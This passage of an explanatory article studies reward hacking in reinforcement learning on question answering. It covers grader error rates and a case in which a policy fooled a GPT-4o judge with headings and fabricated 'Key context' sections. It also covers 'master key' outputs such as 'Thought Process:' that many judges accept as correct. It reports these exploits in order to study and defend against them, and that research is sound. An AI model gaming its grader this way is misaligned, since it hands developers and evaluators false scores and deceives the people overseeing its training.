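# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning on question answering: false jumps in benchmark scores

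## How answers are graded and rewarded in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers use it to improve language models' answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, medicine and many other subjects. Training produces far too many answers for people to score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, describes a run with around 144,000 questions and 64 sampled answers to each, so a single pass would produce about nine million answers. Developers therefore use automatic graders, which make mistakes. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit those mistakes, raising its score without improving its answers. If a similar grader also scores the benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, the benchmark scores can jump too.

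### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is an answer sampled from it during training. One question in the *HotpotQA* dataset (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) asks, without naming him, for the earlier band of the member of the rock group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The reference answer, which is the answer stored in the dataset as correct, is Malfunkshun. A reader needs two Wikipedia articles to find it, one that gives the musician's name (Andrew Wood) and another that connects him with Malfunkshun.

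The policy answers the question several times, and because it picks each word partly at random, the answers differ. Suppose four rollouts end in Malfunkshun, Pearl Jam, Green River and Soundgarden. The grader compares each with the reference answer and gives a training reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. When the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

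The training algorithm then has to turn the four scores into a change in the policy. Most of the published cases use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be at each point. GRPO drops that model and compares each answer with the others in its group. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

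$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more probable the next time, a negative one less probable. In the example the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so Malfunkshun gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the convention affects the estimate.)

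The grader produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer, such as Pearl Jam, and a false negative when it rejects a right one.

| Final answer | Reward, no mistake | Advantage | Reward, Pearl Jam accepted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Pearl Jam | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Green River | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Soundgarden | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

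The wrong answer now gets the same advantage as the right one, and the right one's advantage has shrunk. The problem is worse on a question that the policy cannot answer. If all four rollouts are wrong and the grader accepts one, that one gets the full advantage of +1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, in general, when nearly all answers in a group score alike, the standard deviation is small and the advantage is larger. If all four score exactly alike, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

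The version of GRPO that scores only finished answers gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the advantage of the whole answer. A heading or stock phrase at the top therefore gets as much credit as the word that answers the question. If answers with the heading score better on average, for whatever reason, the policy will write the heading more often.

GRPO restrains how much the model changes in two ways. It limits how much credit a token can earn from a change in its probability within one update, and it adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Neither restraint depends on whether the answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, states that GRPO amplifies whatever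 the grader accepts, including false positives.

### Four kinds of grader

A rule checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. It most often errs by rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2 or 180 minutes for 3 hours. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They compared the checkers' verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they had found to agree closely with human verdicts on 1,000 examples. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and more than 40% on general science questions. The checkers also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve harder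 questions and write their solutions in more varied ways.

Whether a checker accepts a correct answer depends heavily on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers were given the same reference answers, rewritten in mathematically identical forms, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found a rule that accepts wrong answers if they are off by one and the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

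An LLM judge is a general large language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. It can handle paraphrased answers, so it suits questions about facts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used one for their benchmark SimpleQA. A prompted ChatGPT model receives the response and the reference answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". They read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two grades. This is very good accuracy, but the responses came from models that had not trained against this judge.

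Model judges do worse on mathematics, where they tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

Developers can also make a trained verifier by fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on labelled examples, to judge answers against a reference. Huang and colleagues tested several on hard cases, answers that a rule checker had already rejected. One verifier with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 86% of the right answers among them, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. General models of the same size accepted roughly half of the right answers, and about a third of the answers they accepted were wrong. Yet some of the verifiers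 that did better in this test were easier to exploit once a policy trained against them, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well a verifier resists exploitation in training. Trained models can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

Long answers to open questions, such as medical advice, seldom match a single reference answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses to score the answer. One criterion might be that a reply about chest pain tells the user to seek emergency care. The judge's more common mistake is again to credit a criterion that the answer does not meet. On medical rubrics, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly denied 6.8% of met ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. The rubric can also leave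 out something important, which a better judge would not fix.

The stored answers also contain errors. Wei and colleagues estimate SimpleQA's error rate at around 3%, mostly from ambiguous questions and sources that contradict each other. Some methods store no reference answer and treat the policy's most frequent answer as correct, so they reward a mistake if most rollouts share it.

How much all this harms training depends on more than the error rate. Write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors fall at random, an answer whose correct score is $r^*$ (1 or 0) receives on average

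$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With the MATH-500 figures, that factor is about 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the model judge. Random errors at the judge's rates would therefore halve the signal without changing its direction, and the policy would mostly just learn more slowly. The calculation fails when errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its layout or opening words, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. A false positive is exploitable if the policy can learn to trigger it reliably. Even a grader that rarely errs on ordinary answers can have exploitable false positives, and training can make the rare answers that trigger them common.

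### Reward hacking

The true reward is the score that a correct grader would give. Nobody has a fully correct grader, so experimenters estimate the true reward with an oracle, a grader that is stronger or more exact than the one used in training, and plot its scores beside the training reward. They also have to decide what counts as correct. Most researchers working on question answering check only the final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, object that this is narrow, because a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

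Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They say it occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some policy $\pi'$ scores higher than another policy $\pi$ on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If it earns points for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

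Safe proxies of that sort are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may behave in any way, including randomly, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. This result shows only that hacking is possible. A training run may never find a policy that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, so the practical question for any grader is whether training will find one.

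Later definitions of reward hacking differ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the trained policy to have a lower true reward than the policy it started from. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts any behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In question answering, the true reward often stays flat while the training reward rises, sometimes abruptly, and researchers call that reward hacking too. For benchmark scores, the broad definition is the useful one: raising the training reward by means that do not raise the true reward.

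The effect was observed before RLVR. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised policies against a reward model trained to predict preferences. The policies' score from a larger "gold" reward model first rose and then fell. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons.

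### What a rise in score can mean

Five benchmarks recur in the published cases:

- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, most of which call for facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, chosen so that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was not correct.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems from the larger MATH dataset, whose answers, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes, a program can check.
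- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong school students with 15 questions, so one question moves the score on a single paper by almost seven points.
- HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, mostly synthetic, which a judge scores against 48,562 rubric criteria, by the count in *Medmarks* (2026).

A policy's score on one of these may go up after training only because the grader accepts more wrong answers. In the earlier example, the policy still answers Pearl Jam, but in a style that the grader now accepts. Testing on a held-out benchmark, whose questions were not used in training, does not rule this out, because the same grader may score both the training answers and the benchmark, as it did in the run that *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes.

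A score can also rise because the policy more reliably gives correct answers it could already produce. If it answers Malfunkshun in one rollout out of four before training and in all four afterwards, the score rises a great deal, but the policy has learned no new fact about the band. Simpler changes can also raise the score, such as putting the final answer where the rule checker can find it. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only how a program extracts answers can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's earlier training data, is another possible cause, since reinforcement learning may only bring out what the model had already memorised.

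The remaining explanation is that the policy has gained new ability and now solves questions that the starting model would have failed however often it tried. People usually interpret a higher score this way, but it is the hardest of these explanations to establish. The model in *DeepSeekMath* went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH after reinforcement learning. Rule checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, so a gain measured with a rule checker is unlikely to come from a fooled grader. But the two percentages don't show whether the model learned new mathematics or became more consistent at the mathematics it already knew.

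## The SimpleQA jump of a model trained on HotpotQA

Jinyan Su found a false jump in training runs meant for another purpose. One model's SimpleQA score rose from about 5% to about 95%, although its training data contained none of the benchmark's questions. Su's April 2026 blog post, *When the Judge Gets Played*, gives the results of each test used to explain the jump. The tests show convincingly that the model had not learned the answers, but they explain less well why the judge accepted wrong ones, and they don't examine most of the climb to 95%.

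### Sixteen runs and one outlier

Su's project, AbReward, aims to teach reasoning models to abstain, which means declining to answer when a question has no answer. Training for reasoning tends to make models worse at this. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that reasoning fine-tuning degraded abstention by 24% on average. Su wanted a combination of rewards that would teach abstention while preserving the model's mathematics and general question answering. The sweep tried four reward mixes on each of four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) The mixes were:

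- mathematics problems only, with an automatic check of the answer;
- HotpotQA only;
- 45% HotpotQA, 45% mathematics and 5% from each of two abstention datasets;
- 40% HotpotQA, 40% mathematics and 10% from each abstention dataset.

All 16 runs used GRPO. For HotpotQA, GPT-4o judged each response against the reference answer, using the grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a long text with worked examples and rules for edge cases. A verdict of "correct" gave a reward of 1. "Incorrect" and "not attempted" both gave 0, so in the HotpotQA-only runs a wrong guess was rewarded no less than declining to answer.

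Su evaluated the models on 150 questions from each of several benchmarks, including HotpotQA and SimpleQA-verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. GPT-4o judged these answers too.

Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA alone, stayed near 5% on SimpleQA for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its score rose to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. None of the other 15 runs had a similar jump.

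A score of 95% was hard to believe because SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and training on HotpotQA supplies few of them. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) reports much smaller gains from similar training. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was trained on 10,000 factual questions and 10,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised its SimpleQA score from 18.9% to 23.6%, and the paper's own method, which starts some rollouts with the opening words of a direct answer, raised it to 28.3%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 54.3% without any of this training. As in the HotpotQA training, a language model supplied the reward for factual questions, so part of the gains from training may be false and the real gains even smaller.

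### Looking for the reference answer

Su first tested the responses without a judge, by checking whether each one contained the reference answer or at least its significant words. The responses came from the end of training and covered a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions. The table below converts Su's percentages to counts. Its last two columns follow from what Su calls the phantom rate, the share of accepted answers that lack the reference answer.

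| Model | Accepted by the judge | Contained the reference | Accepted, with the reference | Accepted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 8 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 47 | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, mix with 45% HotpotQA | 7 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Training on HotpotQA raised the number of answers the judge accepted from 8 to 47 (31.3%), while the number containing the reference fell from 12 to 10 (6.7%). The number of accepted answers with the reference stayed at seven, so the whole increase came from answers without it, which rose from 1 to 40 (85% of the 47 accepted).

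Of the 47 responses the judge accepted as correct, 7 (15%) contained the reference. The summary at the top of the post mistakenly gives this share as 6.7%, which is the share among all 150 responses (10 of 150). The error makes the judge look worse than it was but does not change the conclusion.

If an answer counts as right exactly when it contains the reference, the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.7% before training to 29% after, although the judge and its prompt stayed the same. Before training, 12 answers were right and the judge rejected 5 of them; 138 were wrong and it accepted 1. After training, 10 were right and it rejected 3; 140 were wrong and it accepted 40. The rate before training agrees well with Wei and colleagues' check of the SimpleQA grader, which covered only answers from models that had not trained against it.

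Part of any false positive rate may have nothing to do with training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of policies trained against judges of different sizes, removes that part with a measure called the fooled fraction:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

Here FPR is the current share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the share before training. Su's counts give $h$ = 0.28. In that study, too, judges came to accept more held-out answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Those judges did not see the reference answer, whereas GPT-4o had it in the prompt and only needed to compare answers with it, which makes the 40 acceptances more surprising.

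Word matching misses right answers that are worded differently, and it credits responses that mention the reference but settle on another answer. Wrongly credited responses may explain why the judge rejected 5 of the 12 matching answers before training. Missed answers are more worrying here, because any that the judge correctly accepted would count among the 40 accepted answers without the reference. But they cannot account for many of the 40, since the judge accepted only one or two answers without the reference in each of the other three rows. The trained model also wrote longer responses, which were more likely to contain the right words by accident.

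Su does not report reading the 40 answers, which would have settled the matter. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports such a check on 300 answers that a judge had accepted and a program had marked wrong. The program was mistaken about 5.7% of them. At the same rate, about two of Su's 40 answers would be right. The comparison is loose because that program parsed solutions to problems, while Su's program looked for names and dates.

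On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 76 of 150 answers from the same model, but 56 of those 76 (74%) did not contain the reference answer. The exploit therefore worked on the training distribution as well as on SimpleQA.

### Judging the same answers again

The judge ran at a temperature of 0.5, which means it picked its words partly at random and could give different verdicts on the same answer. To find out whether the high score was luck, Su had it grade the saved responses five more times. It accepted 51, 48, 48, 50 and 51 of the 150 SimpleQA answers, and 77, 73, 75, 75 and 77 of the HotpotQA answers. Between 95% and 97% of answers got the same verdict in all five rounds.

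This rules out noise in the judge as the cause. Because the test reused the same questions and responses, it doesn't measure the sampling error of a 150-question benchmark or show whether a second training run would produce the same result. The judge's consistency still matters for training, because a policy can learn to exploit only errors that recur.

### What the policy had learned to write

Su then read the outputs and counted stylistic features. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's responses contained third-level headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a section labelled "Key context", compared with at most 13% in any other run. The responses were also much longer and used bold text, bullet points, numbered lists and labels such as "Clarification" and "Final Answer".

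An answer in this style to the earlier question about Mother Love Bone might start with a heading, give several bullet points about the Seattle music scene, and end with "Final Answer: Pearl Jam" in bold. The reference answer is Malfunkshun, so the response is wrong regardless of its formatting.

Su concludes that the formatting left the factual content alone and changed only how GPT-4o perceived it. That is probably too simple, because Su also describes the "Key context" sections as fabricated. They add claims that appear to support the wrong answer, and these claims may have influenced GPT-4o's judgments instead of, or as well as, the headings. The counts cannot separate the two effects, because the policy learned the headings and the invented context together. Su does not report the acceptance rates of responses with and without a "Key context" section, which would have helped narrow the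 question.

### Reformatting the answers

Su next tried to isolate the effect of layout. Su told GPT-4o to rewrite the saved responses with headings, bullets and other structure, without changing the underlying answers. The original judge then graded the new versions. Su repeated this with a second model, labelled "GPT-5 (o3)". GPT-5 and o3 are different OpenAI models, so it is unclear which one Su used, but this report calls it GPT-5. The table gives the number of accepted answers out of 150.

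| Model | Benchmark | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 8 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics only | SimpleQA | 5 | 22 | not given |
| Qwen3-4B, mix with 45% HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 7 | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 47 | 62 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | HotpotQA | 36 | 47 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B, mix with 45% HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 36 | 55 | 59 |
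| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 76 | 70 | 68 |

Reformatting raised the scores of every model that had not learned the exploit, by 7 to 13 percentage points with GPT-4o and 12 to 17 with GPT-5. If the rewriting did not change the answers, GPT-4o as a judge is strongly biased toward structured responses, and anyone using it to compare two models could mistake a difference in layout for a difference in knowledge.

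Su writes that the model that had learned the exploit "barely moves" under reformatting because it already sits at a local optimum of the judge's bias. The HotpotQA results fit this explanation, since the model's score fell slightly with both reformatters. On SimpleQA, however, GPT-4o's rewriting raised its score by 15 answers, or 10.0 points, about as much as the 17 or 18 answers that the other models gained. A model that had already fully exploited the judge's bias should have had little left to gain. The exploiting model differed clearly from the others on SimpleQA only with GPT-5's rewriting, when it lost two answers while the others gained 22 and 26.

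The SimpleQA loss of two is smaller than the variation of three in repeated judging of identical answers, so it does not show a real change. The HotpotQA losses of six and eight are slightly larger than the variation of four in repeated judging, and may be real. This evidence supports the claim that the exploiting model usually gains nothing from extra structure, but it is not enough to support Su's stronger claim that the model's high scores come entirely from formatting.

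The size of the gains supports the same conclusion. Reformatting raised the untrained model's accepted answers from 8 to 26 or 30, while training raised them to 47, so generic structure reproduces about half of the rise. The policy presumably found something more effective than what a reformatter adds when asked for headings and bullets, and the invented context is an obvious candidate. One could test this by deleting the invented context from the saved responses, keeping the headings, and judging the responses again.

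The reformatters may not have followed the instruction to leave the answers alone, and Su reports no check. GPT-4o and GPT-5 store far more facts than a model with four billion parameters, and occasionally correcting a wrong date or name would raise the score even if the judge were unbiased. The gains may have been larger with GPT-5 because its layouts were more persuasive or because it corrected more mistakes. However, GPT-5 also had about 100 rejected wrong answers from the exploiting model to correct, and that model's score did not rise. The rewriting may also have removed features that the judge had been rewarding, which could have cancelled out any gain from corrections.

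The reference-match test could resolve this with little work. Before reformatting, 12 of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers contained the reference answer. If about 12 still contained it afterwards, the jump from 8 accepted answers to 26 or 30 must come from the judge. If 30 contained it, the experiment would mostly have measured the reformatter's knowledge.

### The same judge in training and testing

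Researchers use held-out questions to detect memorisation. Memorised training answers don't help a model with new questions, so a higher score on new questions normally means the model has learned something more general. In Su's run, the general thing the model had learned was a way of writing that GPT-4o accepted. GPT-4o also graded SimpleQA by the same standard, so it accepted the same style on the new questions.

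Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which of a grader's errors carry over to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". For some runs they built graders with controlled errors. One such grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function so that they followed no visible pattern. After training, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The drop on new questions shows that the model had memorised particular wrong answers.

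Another grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more. The policy could learn this pattern and apply it to any question, and it wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. To measure the carry-over, Yue and Vance divide the effect on held-out questions by the effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.67 for long answers, 0.01 for the answers chosen by the hash function, and 0.09 for the wrong answers that one ordinary judge accepted and other judges did not.

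Their most extreme example resembles Su's. In one of three training runs without the KL penalty, a small model from IBM's Granite family answered 590 of 718 held-out questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. With the penalty, no run gave the same answer to more than 2.1% of held-out questions.

A change of style that carries over can also improve accuracy. When Yue and Vance trained a Llama model with OLMo as the judge, it began to answer in full sentences, twice as long as before, and on one dataset it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. A sudden change of style is therefore a reason to check the answers, because the style alone doesn't show whether they got better, got worse or stayed the same.

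Other experiments use the same grader for training and testing without any visible jump in scores. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) describes models that learn to search for information about images and are usually rewarded for exactly matching the reference answer. In a side experiment, GPT-4o assigned the reward instead, using the same prompt as in the evaluation, and average accuracy was 3.8 points higher, at 59.5%. *MMSearch-R1* attributes the gain to avoiding the false negatives of exact matching, which is plausible. Some of the gain could also come from answers better fitted to GPT-4o, but we can't tell how much from GPT-4o's own scores. Su noticed a problem because a score of 95% was absurd, whereas a gain of four points would have looked like ordinary progress.

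### The gap between 95% and 31%

Su's training curve reaches about 95% on SimpleQA, or roughly 142 of 150 answers marked correct, but the snapshot from the end of training has 47 correct. On HotpotQA, the curve reaches about 95% and the snapshot scores 50.7%. Su calls the snapshot cleaner but does not explain why its scores are lower.

The policy may have lost part of the exploit before training ended. The snapshot may also have used different generation settings, such as another prompt or length limit, under which the policy wrote in the rewarded style less often. The random choice of 150 questions could shift a score by several points, but not by 64.

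The gap matters because every test used the snapshot. Together, the test results account for a rise from 8 accepted answers to 47. If the policy still had only about ten right answers when the curve peaked, the judge must have been accepting roughly 95% of the wrong ones. The gains from reformatting, 12 to 17 points, are far too small to explain that rate. It looks more like the cases in which judges accepted answers with no content, and the answers at the peak may have contained something that had become less common by the end. Running the reference-match and style tests on a checkpoint from the peak, if one survives, would show whether the answers had changed in this way.

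### Why only one run?

The exploit appeared in one of 16 runs, but four of those trained only on mathematics and could not have learned it, because they received no reward from the question-answering judge. That leaves one in 12. Eight of the 12 mixed HotpotQA with other data. With batches of equal size, a run with 45% HotpotQA needs about 890 steps to cover as many HotpotQA questions as the exploiting run covered in 400, and a run with 40% needs 1,000. The other four runs trained on HotpotQA alone, and the exploit appeared in one of them.

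A policy can learn to exploit a judge's error only after it happens to write an answer that triggers the error. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates the chance of this from how often the policy already writes a given kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. In the paper's experiments, a kind of answer that made up about 4% of responses and was accepted about 10% of the time would earn about one reward per step, or 300 over a run of 300 steps. Policies had exploited a judge with a deliberately built loophole at about that rate. The paper did not consider training worthwhile when the expected number of rewards stayed below 0.17 per step, or about 50 over the run.

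Qwen3-4B may simply have written more "Key context" sections early on than the other models, or received a few lucky rewards for them. Su did not report how often each model used the style at the start and did not repeat the run with a different random seed, so we cannot tell whether the small model was especially prone to this exploit or whether another run of the same model would have failed to learn it. A later section on the arithmetic of takeoff explains how a small early difference could produce such different curves.

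As of early December 2026, neither the AbReward paper nor any attempt to replicate the jump appears to be public. The closest independent report is by Mao and colleagues, who also used the SimpleQA grading prompt in reinforcement learning on factual questions. They warn that weaker judges accept overlong wrong answers. This supports the idea that length played a role in Su's case, but it does not confirm the effect of headings or the sudden rise in score.

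### The replacement judge

Su afterwards replaced the judge with a much simpler one. The new judge has a five-line prompt and checks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference answer. GPT-4o's old instructions had included rules on numerical tolerance, incomplete names, hedging and typing errors. Su also lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0, the output limit from ten tokens to four, and the number of possible verdicts from three to two. Su reports training many more combinations of models, data and prompts since then without seeing reward hacking again.

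The short prompt may well be harder to exploit, but this record is weak evidence for that. All the settings changed together, so any of them could be responsible, or none. The exploit was also rare under the old judge. If each run had a one in 12 chance of finding it, there would be a 35% chance that 12 further runs with the old judge would all miss it. It would take 35 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%, and Su says only "many", without giving a number.

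Su could compare the two judges directly, without any training, by giving the new judge the saved answers that the old one wrongly accepted, then changing the prompt, temperature and output limit one at a time. Even if the new judge rejected those answers, a policy trained against it could find a different exploit. Su uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so an exploit that raised scores by a few points, without an abrupt change at step 400, could still be mistaken for learning.

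## Judges and verifiers that accepted empty answers

The judge in Su's run accepted long, orderly answers, and it took several tests to show that they were wrong. In two other training runs, the policy ended up writing outputs that contained no answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought Process:". In both runs, the grader had the reference answer in its prompt and did well on ordinary answers, but it still rewarded these outputs.

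### A policy that stopped answering

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection drawn from the web. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with the reference answer and rewarded a match. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, so this kind of exploit does not depend on GRPO.

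During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Neither happened in a comparison run that did not collapse. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions from the same collection. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the other responses were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of all these responses correct.

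The model scored 90% on held-out questions even though it had stopped answering questions. As with Su's model, using new questions did not prevent the false score because the same judge graded them. Here, though, reading a few outputs was enough to find the cause, without matching words or reformatting responses.

The run did penalise drift from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.01, and a rough calculation suggests why this had so little effect. If a policy always gives the same response $y_0$, its KL divergence from the starting model is

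$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \frac{1}{p_0(y_0)}$$

where $p_0(y_0)$ is the probability that the starting model gives that response. Suppose the starting model would write "Thought Process:" and stop once in 10,000 tries. The divergence is then 9.2 and the penalty 0.09, while the response earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten. Even at one in a billion the penalty would be only 0.21. (The run also rescaled its rewards, which changes the exact trade-off.) A short, fixed response is a cheap way to move far from the starting model.

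### Which judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues wrote ten empty responses, which they call master keys, to find out how common the weakness was. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others were openers such as "Solution" in several languages. They gave these to 12 judges, along with real questions and reference answers from five datasets. They prompted the general models to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

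The table shows how often ten of the judges accepted the empty responses and how accurate they were on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of whether a grader judges ordinary answers correctly. The last three are trained verifiers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst response and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
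| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its results in the other two columns. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty responses.

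The rates also vary widely between datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on multi-subject questions and 28.2% on old AIME problems. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 17.3% of the multi-subject questions and 87.0% of the AIME problems. A developer who tried a few empty answers on one dataset could easily conclude that an unsafe judge was safe.

Su's judge was GPT-4o, which in these tests accepted "Thought process:" on 28.9% of the multi-subject questions. Su used a different grading prompt, so this is only weak evidence that Su's policy was writing nearly empty answers when its score peaked at 95%.

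Blocking known phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million words and short sentences for phrases similar in meaning to the English openers, and tried a few of the matches on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions.

### Larger judges and the question in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models as judges and found that larger models were not consistently better at rejecting empty responses. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with human ones. Acceptance was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion.

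They think the largest models accept empty responses because these models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, mostly ignoring the response. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. If they are right, a judge that cannot see the question should be much harder to fool, so they removed the question from the prompt. The table gives the average share of empty responses accepted.

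| Dataset | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The question clearly matters, but I would not take this as proof that the judge solves it.

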